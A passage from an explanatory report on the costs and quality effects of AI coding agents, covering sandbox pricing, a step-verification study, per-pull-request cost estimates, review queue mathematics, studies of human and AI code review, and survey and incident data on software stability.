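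A micro virtual machine gives each sandbox its own kernel and a minimal set of simulated hardware, so an attacker also has to break through the layer that separates virtual machines. Amazon designed one such system, Firecracker, to start a kernel in about an eighth of a second and add less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine. At GitHub's two-core Linux rate, that start-up time costs about a thousandth of a cent. For most teams, the extra start-up time and memory don't justify choosing the weaker barrier.

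GitHub's own agent runs on Actions, so its sandbox costs the same as a CI machine. An hour costs $0.36 on two-core Linux, $1.32 on eight-core Linux and $3.72 on macOS. The machine usually keeps running while the agent waits for the model to respond, so part of the cost is for idle time. Some systems avoid this by saving a sandbox's state and pausing it, or by starting many copies from one prepared state.

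Realistic dependencies cost much more than isolation. To find the invoice fault in the online shop, an agent would need a running invoice program, a database with plausible orders and a stand-in for the payment company. It would also need a reason to compare the invoice with the checkout.

Suppose this full copy needs an eight-core machine and takes five minutes to start and fill with data. The larger machine adds 96 cents an hour, and each start costs 11 cents, thousands of times as much as starting a micro virtual machine. If the agent makes three attempts in parallel, the team needs three copies, because attempts that share a database can overwrite each other's orders and cause false failures.

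Someone also has to keep the copy similar to the live system. At 60 dollars an hour, spending one eight-hour day on this each month costs 480 dollars, enough to rent a two-core machine for more than 1,300 hours. Real customer data would make the tests more realistic but would also expose private information to the agent. A team can use simplified stand-ins instead, but these repeat the assumptions of the people who wrote them. If someone writing a fake invoice program wrongly assumed that shipping was free at exactly 50 dollars, the test would pass but the real invoice would be wrong.

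### Checking an agent's steps selectively

A team can also spend money on checking an agent's decisions while it works. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. The model scores each action the agent proposes, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test, before the agent takes it. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent generates alternatives, the model scores them all, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

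To train the verifier, Zou and colleagues took 500 successful runs by stronger agents and generated several possible actions at each step. They ran the actions, and a larger model graded the results. They then tested the verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent.

| Method | Steps checked | Relative cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra checks | 0% | 1.00 | 75.47% |
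| Selected steps, trained small model | 3.43% | 1.09 | 77.20% |
| Every step, untrained small model | 100% | 2.26 | 76.40% |
| Every step, the agent's own model | 100% | 3.35 | 75.27% |
| Three full attempts, the agent's model chooses | None | 3.50 | 75.85% |
| Three full attempts, perfect choice | None | 3.00 | 82.20% |

An average run had about 46 steps, so the selective method compared alternatives at only one or two of them. Concentrating the verification budget on those steps solved more tasks than spreading it across every step, at less than half the cost.

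The gain over no extra checks, 1.73 percentage points, is less certain because the reported spread was ±1.40 points without the verifier and ±0.87 with it. Luck is a less likely explanation given that a second agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved by a similar amount, from 72.60% to 74.27%, at 1.13 times the cost. But Zou and colleagues counted running the small model as free. Even without that expense, the cost per solved task with MiniMax-M2.7 rose by about 7%.

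The last two rows of the table show that at least one of the three parallel attempts was correct on 82.20% of tasks, but letting the agent's own model choose among them did hardly better than a single attempt. The 82.20% figure assumes a perfect choice made with the benchmark's hidden answers, which no real project has. Tripling the number of attempts is therefore mostly wasted unless the team can reliably recognize a correct one.

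### The bill for one merged change

This example estimates the cost of an ordinary agentic pull request. It assumes six runs of ten 12-minute CI jobs, two hours in a two-core sandbox, 15 minutes of review by someone who costs 100 dollars an hour, and 5 dollars for model tokens. The token figure is only illustrative because the cost varies greatly with the task and the model. Dividing each amount by the 71.5% merge rate spreads the cost of rejected pull requests over the ones that merge.

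| Item | Calculation | Per pull request | Per merged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI | 6 × $0.72 | $4.32 | $6.04 |
| Sandbox | 2 hours × $0.36 | $0.72 | $1.01 |
| Model tokens | Assumed | $5.00 | $6.99 |
| Review | 0.25 hours × $100 | $25.00 | $34.97 |
| Total | | $35.04 | $49.01 |

Review makes up 71% of the total cost. The sandbox accounts for only 2%, and doubling its price would add a dollar. The table probably overstates the cost of rejected changes, since a reviewer can often reject a bad one quickly. If rejected pull requests took only five minutes each to review, the total would fall to about 42 dollars, and review would still make up two-thirds.

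The bill per merged change depends heavily on the merge rate. At Copilot's rate of 41%, it would be about 86 dollars. Across GitHub, about 130 million pull requests merged in August and up to 275 million were opened in September, which also suggests a rate below 71.5%, although the counts cover different months. At a rate of 50%, the bill would be 70 dollars.

The bill also leaves out the time people spend on failed runs. If a quarter of the six runs failed and a person investigated each failure at CQSE's average of $5.67, this would add about $8.50 per pull request, twice the cost of the CI runs. An agent can do much of this work, but this uses more tokens.

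CI alone would cost more than the review only if each run cost more than about $4.17. An hour-long suite of ten parallel Linux jobs would fall below that, at $3.60 a run, although six such runs plus the sandbox and the model would cost slightly more than the reviewer. The same ten 12-minute jobs on macOS would exceed it, at $7.44 a run and almost $45 for six. If the jobs needed machines with graphics processors at 5 cents a minute, six runs would cost $36. A device farm, which rents out real phones for testing, could cost still more. Ten phones for 12 minutes at 15 cents a minute each would cost $18 a run, or $108 for six.

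Parallel attempts can also make the machines and the model cost more than review. If an agent makes three attempts and each goes through all six CI runs, the machines and the model cost about $30, while reviewing the winning attempt costs $25. If only the winning attempt goes through CI, the machines and the model cost about $21.

A more expensive model would do the same once its tokens cost more than 25 dollars, but teams have some control over that cost. Constantin reports Microsoft's claim that its Copilot Fusion system, which chooses a model for each step, came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 Max on a coding index at half the cost.

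The bill also helps show whether the selective checks that Zou and colleagues tested are worth their cost. A 9% increase in a 5-dollar model bill is 45 cents per attempt. If every wrong attempt went through CI and a full review before someone rejected it, each would waste about 35 dollars, and preventing 1.73 failures per 100 attempts would save 61 cents per attempt. The checks would then save slightly more than they cost. If CI caught half of the wrong attempts before a person looked at them, the checks would cost more than they saved.

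In the ordinary case, an organization can save much more by shortening reviews than by cutting tests. Halving the number of CI runs would save $2.16 per pull request, as much as shortening the review by 78 seconds. If reviewers spent less than six minutes on each change, the machines and the model together would cost more than the review.

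## Code review by people and by AI models

In the example bill for an agentic pull request, human review cost more than the machines and the model together. Review capacity is also the slowest for an organization to expand, because new reviewers have to learn the code first. In the short run, the attention available for review is roughly fixed.

### Why review queues grow suddenly

Delays become serious well before reviewers run out of time completely. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, reviews take $s$ minutes on average but vary in length, and they fill a share $u$ of the time the reviewer has set aside. The average wait before a review starts is then

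$$W = s \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

With 15-minute reviews, a change waits on average 15 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, an hour at 80%, and 4 hours 45 minutes at 95%. If the reviewer sets aside two hours a day, enough for eight reviews, going from 80% to 95% means reviewing 7.6 changes a day instead of 6.4. The reviewer does 19% more work, but the average wait becomes almost five times as long. The formula counts only the hours set aside for review, so a wait of 4 hours 45 minutes lasts more than two working days.

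When more than eight changes arrive a day, the queue keeps growing. Sharing it among several reviewers shortens the wait, but the wait still rises steeply as the reviewers near full capacity, and some changes must go to the one person who knows that part of the code.

Reviewers can also speed up. Suppose a reviewer is busy 60% of the time with reviews that average 15 minutes, and the number of changes doubles. Reviews then have to average 7.5 minutes to leave the reviewer no busier than before, and less than 12.5 minutes to stop the queue from growing. Otherwise, some changes have to go through without a person's review.

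### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper doesn't name the company.

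The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Claude Code alone then cost $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request, not far below the $25 the example bill allowed for review.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on developers having adopted AI tools in different months. It compares each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use didn't change. The result is a causal effect only if adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as those colleagues' output. Adopters' output was not already rising before they adopted, which supports this assumption but can't prove it.

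On this estimate, a developer's output rose by about 12% on adoption and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The rest of the company's increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so the method can't show whether AI caused it. The adoption effect is also uncertain. Two other estimators, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

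The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of changed lines per reviewer probably more than tripled.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
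| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

AI review overtook human review in coverage within months of the announcement. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals, meaning approvals without a comment. (A silent approval differs from a silent merge, in which nobody but the author records any review or comment at all.)

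The company's reviewers did more work than before, but they saw a smaller share of what went into the software. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number with no human review at all rose about ninefold.

Delays followed the pattern the queue formula predicts. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. But the delay across all pull requests recovered, because more of them bypassed this queue.

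These company-wide trends come from one time series, so they can't show that AI alone changed the way people reviewed. Pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review, so human review became less common for both groups. The AI-labeled ones took about 20% longer to merge after their first review. He and colleagues interpret this as extra attention from reviewers, since the number of revision rounds didn't change.

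Signs of problems after merging did not increase. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that less thorough review did no harm. Both measures miss faults that take months to surface, and the company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data can't show whether these fixed old faults or new ones.

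### More code than releases

Data from many more developers show the same mismatch between writing code and finishing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when AI tools were less common, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

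| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The paper's main figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are rounded sums across all three generations of tools. Its figures of 741% more lines and 20% more releases cover only interactive agents, which work alongside the developer. Comparing 741% with 30% would therefore mix different groups of tools. The release figures are also the least certain. Among interactive agents, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases (29%), while the estimates for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

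Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking percentages with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How easily one can replace the other is called the elasticity of substitution. At 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, and below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The estimate is 0.25. In the standard form of such a model, with the weights that best fit the data, a stage's output is

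$$Y = \left(0.75\,X^{-3} + 0.25\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the previous stage's output and $H$ is human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. If $X$ grows without limit and $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ can't exceed 1.59. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Repeating the calculation stage by stage, starting from autocomplete's 228% more lines, gives 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%.

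The value of 0.25 comes from autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Interactive agents increased files, commits and pull requests about three times as much as the model predicts from the extra lines of code, so they must also help with later stages. The limit can therefore change as tools take over more of the work.

The pattern also doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. Human effort in this model also includes deciding what to build and when to release it, and one release can contain many more changes than before. The company's records are better evidence about review because they show reviewers' workload directly.

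### How many agentic pull requests go unreviewed?

Public data seem to conflict on how often agents' pull requests are reviewed. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* found that 79% of merged agentic pull requests in one dataset, AIDev, and 49% in another, MOSAIC-3M, were silent merges. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, also used AIDev but found that agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to receive a review than people's in the same repositories. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, reported that the share of agents' pull requests merged without human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to nearly the level for people's changes by early 2026.

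| Source | Pull requests counted | What counts as review | Share without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, AIDev | Merged, opened June–July 2025 | Another person's comment, or a formal review | 79% |
| The same study, MOSAIC-3M | Merged, opened June–July 2025 | The same | 49% |
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not, in projects with both kinds of author | A comment by a person or an AI reviewer | 29% for agents, 35% for people |
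| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, mid-2025 to early 2026 | A human review | From over 50% toward 14% |

The mix of agents explains much of the gap between 79% and 49%. Codex wrote 77% of the AIDev sample and accounted for 90% of its silent merges. These shares imply that about 92% of Codex's merged pull requests were merged silently, compared with about 35% for the other agents combined. AIDev also lacked file data for about 5,000 of Claude Code's pull requests, so the study excluded nearly all of that agent's work. The 79% figure therefore mostly reflects how people used Codex in the summer of 2025.

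In the same-repository comparison, a pull request counts as reviewed even if only an AI reviewer commented. When Duma and colleagues counted only pull requests in which a person took part, the shares were almost equal, at 30.1% for agents and 30.8% for people. This count leaves out approvals without comments, so the true shares are higher. But 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, which are weak evidence that the person had examined the code.

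MOSAIC-3M also found that, among contributors with no formal role in a project, the odds of a human review were 64% lower for agents' changes than for people's, after allowing for differences such as size. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that reviews were 64% rarer. In percentages, 63.6% of the agents' changes received a review, compared with 82.7% of people's, a substantial gap of 19 points.

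The definition of an independent reviewer also matters when a developer starts an agent and then checks its work. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues collected, 40.1% of agents' pull requests had no reviewer other than the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable share for people's changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer's check is useful for finding faults because the developer didn't write the code. It is less useful for catching a misunderstanding in the instructions, which the developer wrote.

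The trend over time is also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. Human review became rarer at the company that He and colleagues studied, which had reviewed nearly everything at first, and more common in the open-source sample, where many projects had been merging agents' changes unchecked. By early 2026, about 86% of merged agentic pull requests in the open-source sample had a human review, compared with 68% of all pull requests at the company. Human review can clearly decline at a high-volume organization, but claims that people have stopped reviewing agents' work are too broad.

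### Attention without detection

Reviewers say they are stricter with code written by AI agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they needed more evidence to approve AI-written changes. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers describe intentions, and a reviewer with a long queue may behave differently.

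Intending to check carefully may not be enough either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). Sometimes the agent's work was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence.

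A small experiment with set tasks can't establish how often professional reviewers make this mistake in code they know. But it shows why counting approvals is a poor measure of review. It also suggests that a failing test is valuable partly because it helps people see where to look, so cutting tests could also make human review worse.

### What AI reviewers catch, and at what price

An AI reviewer typically starts from the diff, the pull request's description and a copy of the repository. It reads files and searches for related code, then lists possible problems. To measure how well this works, Yang, He and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). Its public part has 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contains a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had spotted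 the bug before the merge, and in the other half the bug got past review.

The AI reviewer is not told that there is a bug. It succeeds if at least two of three judge models find that the bug is among the five problems it ranks highest. The costs below are the researchers' estimates and may differ from what a vendor charges for a review.

| Model | Bugs human reviewers caught | Bugs human reviewers missed | Average cost | Average time |
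|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 | 5 minutes |

These results strongly support AI review. The best model found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, at about an eighth of the cost of the 15-minute human review in the example bill. Its overall rate was 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model five months earlier. AI review is also as thorough for the hundredth change of the day as for the first.

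The benchmark can't show that AI reviewers are better than people overall. People caught exactly half of the bugs only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs that people had missed. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from two large company repositories. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, which accounted for about a fifth of the drop in performance. Training may explain another part, because a model could have seen the open-source projects, and perhaps the fixes, before the test, while the company code was private. Anthropic estimated that its automated reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which also suggests that the open-source results are too optimistic for some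 production systems.

When AI reviewers miss a bug, they have usually opened the right file but failed to identify the problem. In runs of the six largest models, the reviewer opened the file with the bug 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. Reviewers were less likely to succeed on larger changes and on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. The online shop's repair is also a bug fix, and its remaining fault is outside the diff, in a different repository. An AI reviewer would probably approve the repair, as a person would, unless the shop gave the reviewer access to the invoice program and a reason to look there.

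Spending more on each review helps find more bugs, but the return depends on how a team spends the money. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lifted its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Combining five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 4.7 percentage points more bugs, at more than five times the cost. Asking a model for a longer list of findings, ranked by severity, raised the detection rate by as much as 5.8 points at about 10% more cost, although the newest model gained little. Prompts and models change quickly, so a team should test its own setup periodically before buying more computing power.

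### The cost of reading the findings

Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs the reviewers found but didn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and normally no more than one or two of them would concern the known bug. The others may be real problems, matters of taste or mistakes.

Someone has to sort through the AI reviewer's findings. If a reviewer who costs 100 dollars an hour spends a minute on each of six findings, the reading costs 10 dollars, more than three times as much as the model. Suppose one change in a hundred contains a bug that a human reviewer would miss, and the AI reviewer catches 64% of these bugs. AI review is then worth it if an escaped bug costs more than about 460 dollars, counting only the model's cost, or more than about 2,000 dollars, counting the reading time as well. A team can save the reading time by letting the author's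 agent deal with the findings, but then that agent also decides which warnings to ignore.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, offer evidence that many AI review comments are noise. Among pull requests without a formal decision from any reviewer, 45.2% of those with comments only from AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people. In 60% of 98 pull requests that had only AI comments and closed without merging, the researchers classed most of the comments as unimportant.

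The difference in merge rates doesn't measure review quality. None of the AI reviewers in this group approved or rejected anything, so a person still had to decide. Pull requests that no person comments on may be ones nobody wants, which would fail to merge however good the AI's comments were. A reviewer that correctly warned people against bad changes would also have a low merge rate.

The noise figure also has problems. It depends on a list of keywords, so a useful comment without the right words could count as noise. More than a third of the 98 pull requests had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which does a narrower job than a general reviewer. The researchers didn't examine comments on merged pull requests in the same way, so they can't show that noise led to rejection.

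The share of comments that developers act on is a better guide. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from human reviewers but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. Newer models may do better. A team can easily measure this rate and turn off an AI reviewer whose comments developers ignore.

### Errors that author and reviewer share

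An AI reviewer may share blind spots with the model that wrote the change, especially if both are the same model. When it does, the review adds much less evidence than its catch rate suggests.

The experiments with combined reviews give indirect evidence that repeated reviews tend to miss the same bugs. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol missed 34.4% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. If repeated reviews failed independently, three together would miss only about 4% of these bugs and find about 96%, but the combined review found 68.0%.

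Using three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, gave 66.8%, so mixing models brought no advantage. Merging the three lists into one may have caused some of the shortfall by dropping correct findings. But the gap is so large that the models must often have missed the same bugs.

The fact that models miss the same bugs doesn't prove that they are worse at finding bugs in their own code. Some bugs are hard for every reviewer, including people, because the necessary information isn't in the repository. The changes in the benchmark go back to 2015, so people wrote many of them. A direct test would check whether each model misses more of its own bugs than of other models' bugs. Without such a test, a team should be cautious about applying the 71.9% catch rate when a model reviews its own code.

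AI models reviewing code can miss an error by trusting the surrounding text or the faulty line itself. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model in the test endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was meant to do, rather than what it did. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

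Coding agents often write the comments and the description of the change as well as the code, so a misunderstanding can appear in all three. A reviewing model from another company would read the same misleading text. Giving the reviewer the original request without the agent's explanation, or having it run the program, may help more.

Running the code gives a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the author's account of the change, but AI reviewers in these experiments did so in only about 8% of their steps. Claude Opus 5 ran code slightly more often and found a few bugs that the others missed. In one case, it ran part of the video downloader yt-dlp on nine archived web pages and found that the code worked for only two of them.

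### Dividing the work

People and AI reviewers partly make up for each other's weaknesses. In CRBugBench, people were better at finding code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. Together, people and the best model caught 82.1% of the bugs.

That figure adds the model's findings to those of people who had worked without it. In practice, seeing the model's findings can change what a reviewer looks at. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Reviewers might do better if they read the change before the AI's comments, but this uses the attention that the team was trying to save.

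Yang and colleagues conclude that AI review is enough on its own only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. This seems sensible given current catch rates, and it would still save reviewers a lot of time if many changes are of that kind. An organization with a fixed number of reviewers gains little from asking them to approve everything, since that leads to the silent approvals described above. It would do better to decide in advance which changes a person must understand and leave reviewers enough time for those. For the other changes, AI review replaces some of the human verification but little of the human oversight.

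## What thinner checking does to software quality

Fewer tests and quicker reviews should let more faults reach users. But an organization that adopts agents usually makes more changes too, and those changes may be better or worse than before. A simple identity keeps these effects apart:

$$E = N \times f \times m$$

Here $E$ is the number of escaped defects in a period, $N$ is the number of changes, $f$ is the average number of faults in a change before anyone checks it, and $m$ is the share of those faults that every check misses. Thinner checking directly affects only $m$.

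Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, with 8 faults per 100 changes, and its checks miss a quarter of those faults. It then adopts agents that write better code, triples its output and cuts back on checks.

| Situation | Changes | Faults per 100 changes | Share missed | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 8 | 25% | 20 |
| More changes | 3,000 | 8 | 25% | 60 |
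| More and better changes | 3,000 | 6 | 25% | 45 |
| More and better changes, thinner checks | 3,000 | 6 | 40% | 72 |

Faults per change fall by a quarter, but escaped defects rise to 3.6 times their earlier number. To hold escaped defects at 20, the checks would have to catch 89% of faults instead of 75%. In the third row, a manager who tracks escaped defects per 100 changes sees them fall from 2 to 1.5, while customers run into more than twice as many faults.

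Growth in volume can easily matter more than the loss of review. At the company where human review fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%, the number of pull requests tripled. If each review catches 30% of the faults present, the lost coverage would raise $m$ by about 9%, before counting anything the AI reviewers caught.

### More changes at the same fault rate

Figures from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, fit this pattern. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the company averaged 18.5 incidents (disruptions to its live service) per quarter in 2024. It had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, with about 2.5 times as many pull requests as before.

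If its rate of incidents per pull request had stayed the same, Honeycomb would have had about 46 incidents a quarter, or 92 over the two quarters. It had 85, with 32 in the first quarter and 53 in the second. A count of 46 normally varies by about 7 either way, so 32 is low but 53 is unremarkable. Faults take time to surface, which may partly explain why the first quarter looked so much better than the second.

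The multiple of 2.5 matches the growth in merges on the busiest weekdays. But total merges, also given in the post, were roughly twice the 2025 level. A doubling would predict only 74 incidents, so the number of incidents per merge may have risen slightly. Honeycomb also hired engineers and reorganized during this period. The figures can't separate $f$ from $m$, since better changes could have hidden the effect of weaker checks.

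Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI and credits defenses such as feature flags and limited permissions, which keep each failure small. The extra incidents still strained the teams that handled them.

Spotify's merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, the company's head of technology, blames its recent quality problems on the pace of change, not on worse code from AI. In one case, an automated upgrade of an outside component passed Spotify's checks and then failed in production. Singer doesn't say that an AI model wrote the upgrade or that anyone skipped a check, so the case is evidence only of a gap in the checks.

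Singer also describes small regressions that build up across releases, even though each release looks healthy. Suppose a gate allows each release to slow the app by up to 1%, and every release slows it by 0.5%. Every release passes, but after 20 of them the app is about 10% slower. A team that releases twice as often reaches that slowdown in half the time.

### Throughput and instability

The best-known survey on this question comes from DORA, a research program at Google Cloud. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, collected in June and July 2025. Those who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput than otherwise similar respondents, but also higher instability.

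Instability combines two measures. The change fail rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code to the live system) that need immediate intervention, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and made in response to an incident. Both are shares of deployments, so a higher $N$ can't raise them by itself. The finding therefore suggests that $f \times m$ has gone up, which makes it more worrying than Honeycomb's.

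A deployment can contain several changes. If 2% of changes cause a failure, a deployment with one change fails 2% of the time and one with five fails almost 10% of the time. Teams that use AI to write more code and ship it in larger deployments would look less stable even if their code and checks were as good as before.

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, because teams under pressure to move faster tend to put stability second. DORA also found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harmful effects of instability on product performance and burnout, as it might if teams could ship repairs within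 minutes.

The survey is observational and relies on what people report about their own teams. Some teams may have turned to AI because they were already struggling. The survey is mostly not about agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in a largely unsupervised mode. Heavier users also reported better code quality, which suggests that worse changes are not the whole explanation.

DORA followed this in May 2026 with a report on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes its message as being that AI scales up the problems of organizations with poor engineering. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), cites figures from the report of 242% more incidents per pull request and nearly 60% more incidents per month.

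Those two numbers can't describe the same teams over the same period. If incidents rose to 1.6 times their earlier level and incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet the post also reports more completed tasks per team. The post also cites an increase in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. That would be a much smaller effect, and it is an assumption rather than a measurement.

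### Are the changes themselves worse?

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) examined code rather than asking people about it. They matched open-source projects that began merging or receiving agents' pull requests, mostly in spring and summer 2025, with similar projects that had not. They then used the staggered difference-in-differences method described earlier to compare how the two groups changed.

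The study separates 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI-assisted code editor. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Change after adopting agents | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (23 to 51) | +3% (−14 to 23) |
| Lines added | +77% (44 to 116) | −6% (−35 to 36) |
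| Static-analysis warnings | +18% (7 to 29) | +19% (−5 to 49) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% (20 to 51) | +43% (14 to 79) |

Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose in both groups, and the second group had no lasting gain in speed. The estimates adjust for codebase size, so the increase doesn't simply reflect more code.

This is the best evidence here that agents' changes were worse in some respect, but in the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly elevated two months before the first agentic pull request, which an agent can't have caused. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their matched projects may differ from the adopters in ways the method doesn't correct for. Warnings and complexity are also only indirect signs of escaped defects. Many warnings never matter to a user, and the harm from complex code comes later, when the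 next person or agent misreads it, which would raise $f$ for future changes.

There is less evidence on security, but it suggests the same pattern. Bhati describes SWE-chat, a Stanford collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which agents' code had more vulnerabilities than people's. Only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into users' commits, so counting vulnerabilities in generated code could overstate how many ship. Bhati also cites GitHub's claim that automatic scans of its agent's work have stopped hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. A higher $f$ does little harm if a cheap scan catches the extra faults, but it does a lot of harm if the team has turned the scan off.

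### What reverts and short windows miss

Some results show no decline in quality, such as the flat share of reverts and the two-week bug-fix comparison at the company that doubled its output. But both measures would miss many problems.

The total number of faults can rise even if the revert rate stays flat. If pull requests triple at the same revert rate, the company is reversing three times as many changes. The revert rate also excludes faults that a team fixes without undoing the change. When an agent can write a correction in minutes, a team may prefer that to a revert, so the revert rate could fall while faults become more common.

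Short windows have a different problem, which is that they can miss most escaped defects. Suppose half of all escaped defects come to light within 60 days, and half of the remainder in each 60 days after that. A two-week window then catches only about 15% of them. If 1,000 changes contain 20 escaped defects, about three appear in the window. If the number rises to 30, four or five appear, and that difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The shop's invoice fault could easily take months to surface.

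Fast growth in output makes this worse because a large share of a company's changes are recent and have had little time to fail. Incidents per change therefore look low until growth slows.

### When the agent writes the tests

Teams can't measure escaped defects until late, so they rely on passing tests as an early sign of quality. That sign is weaker when the same agent wrote both the change and the tests.

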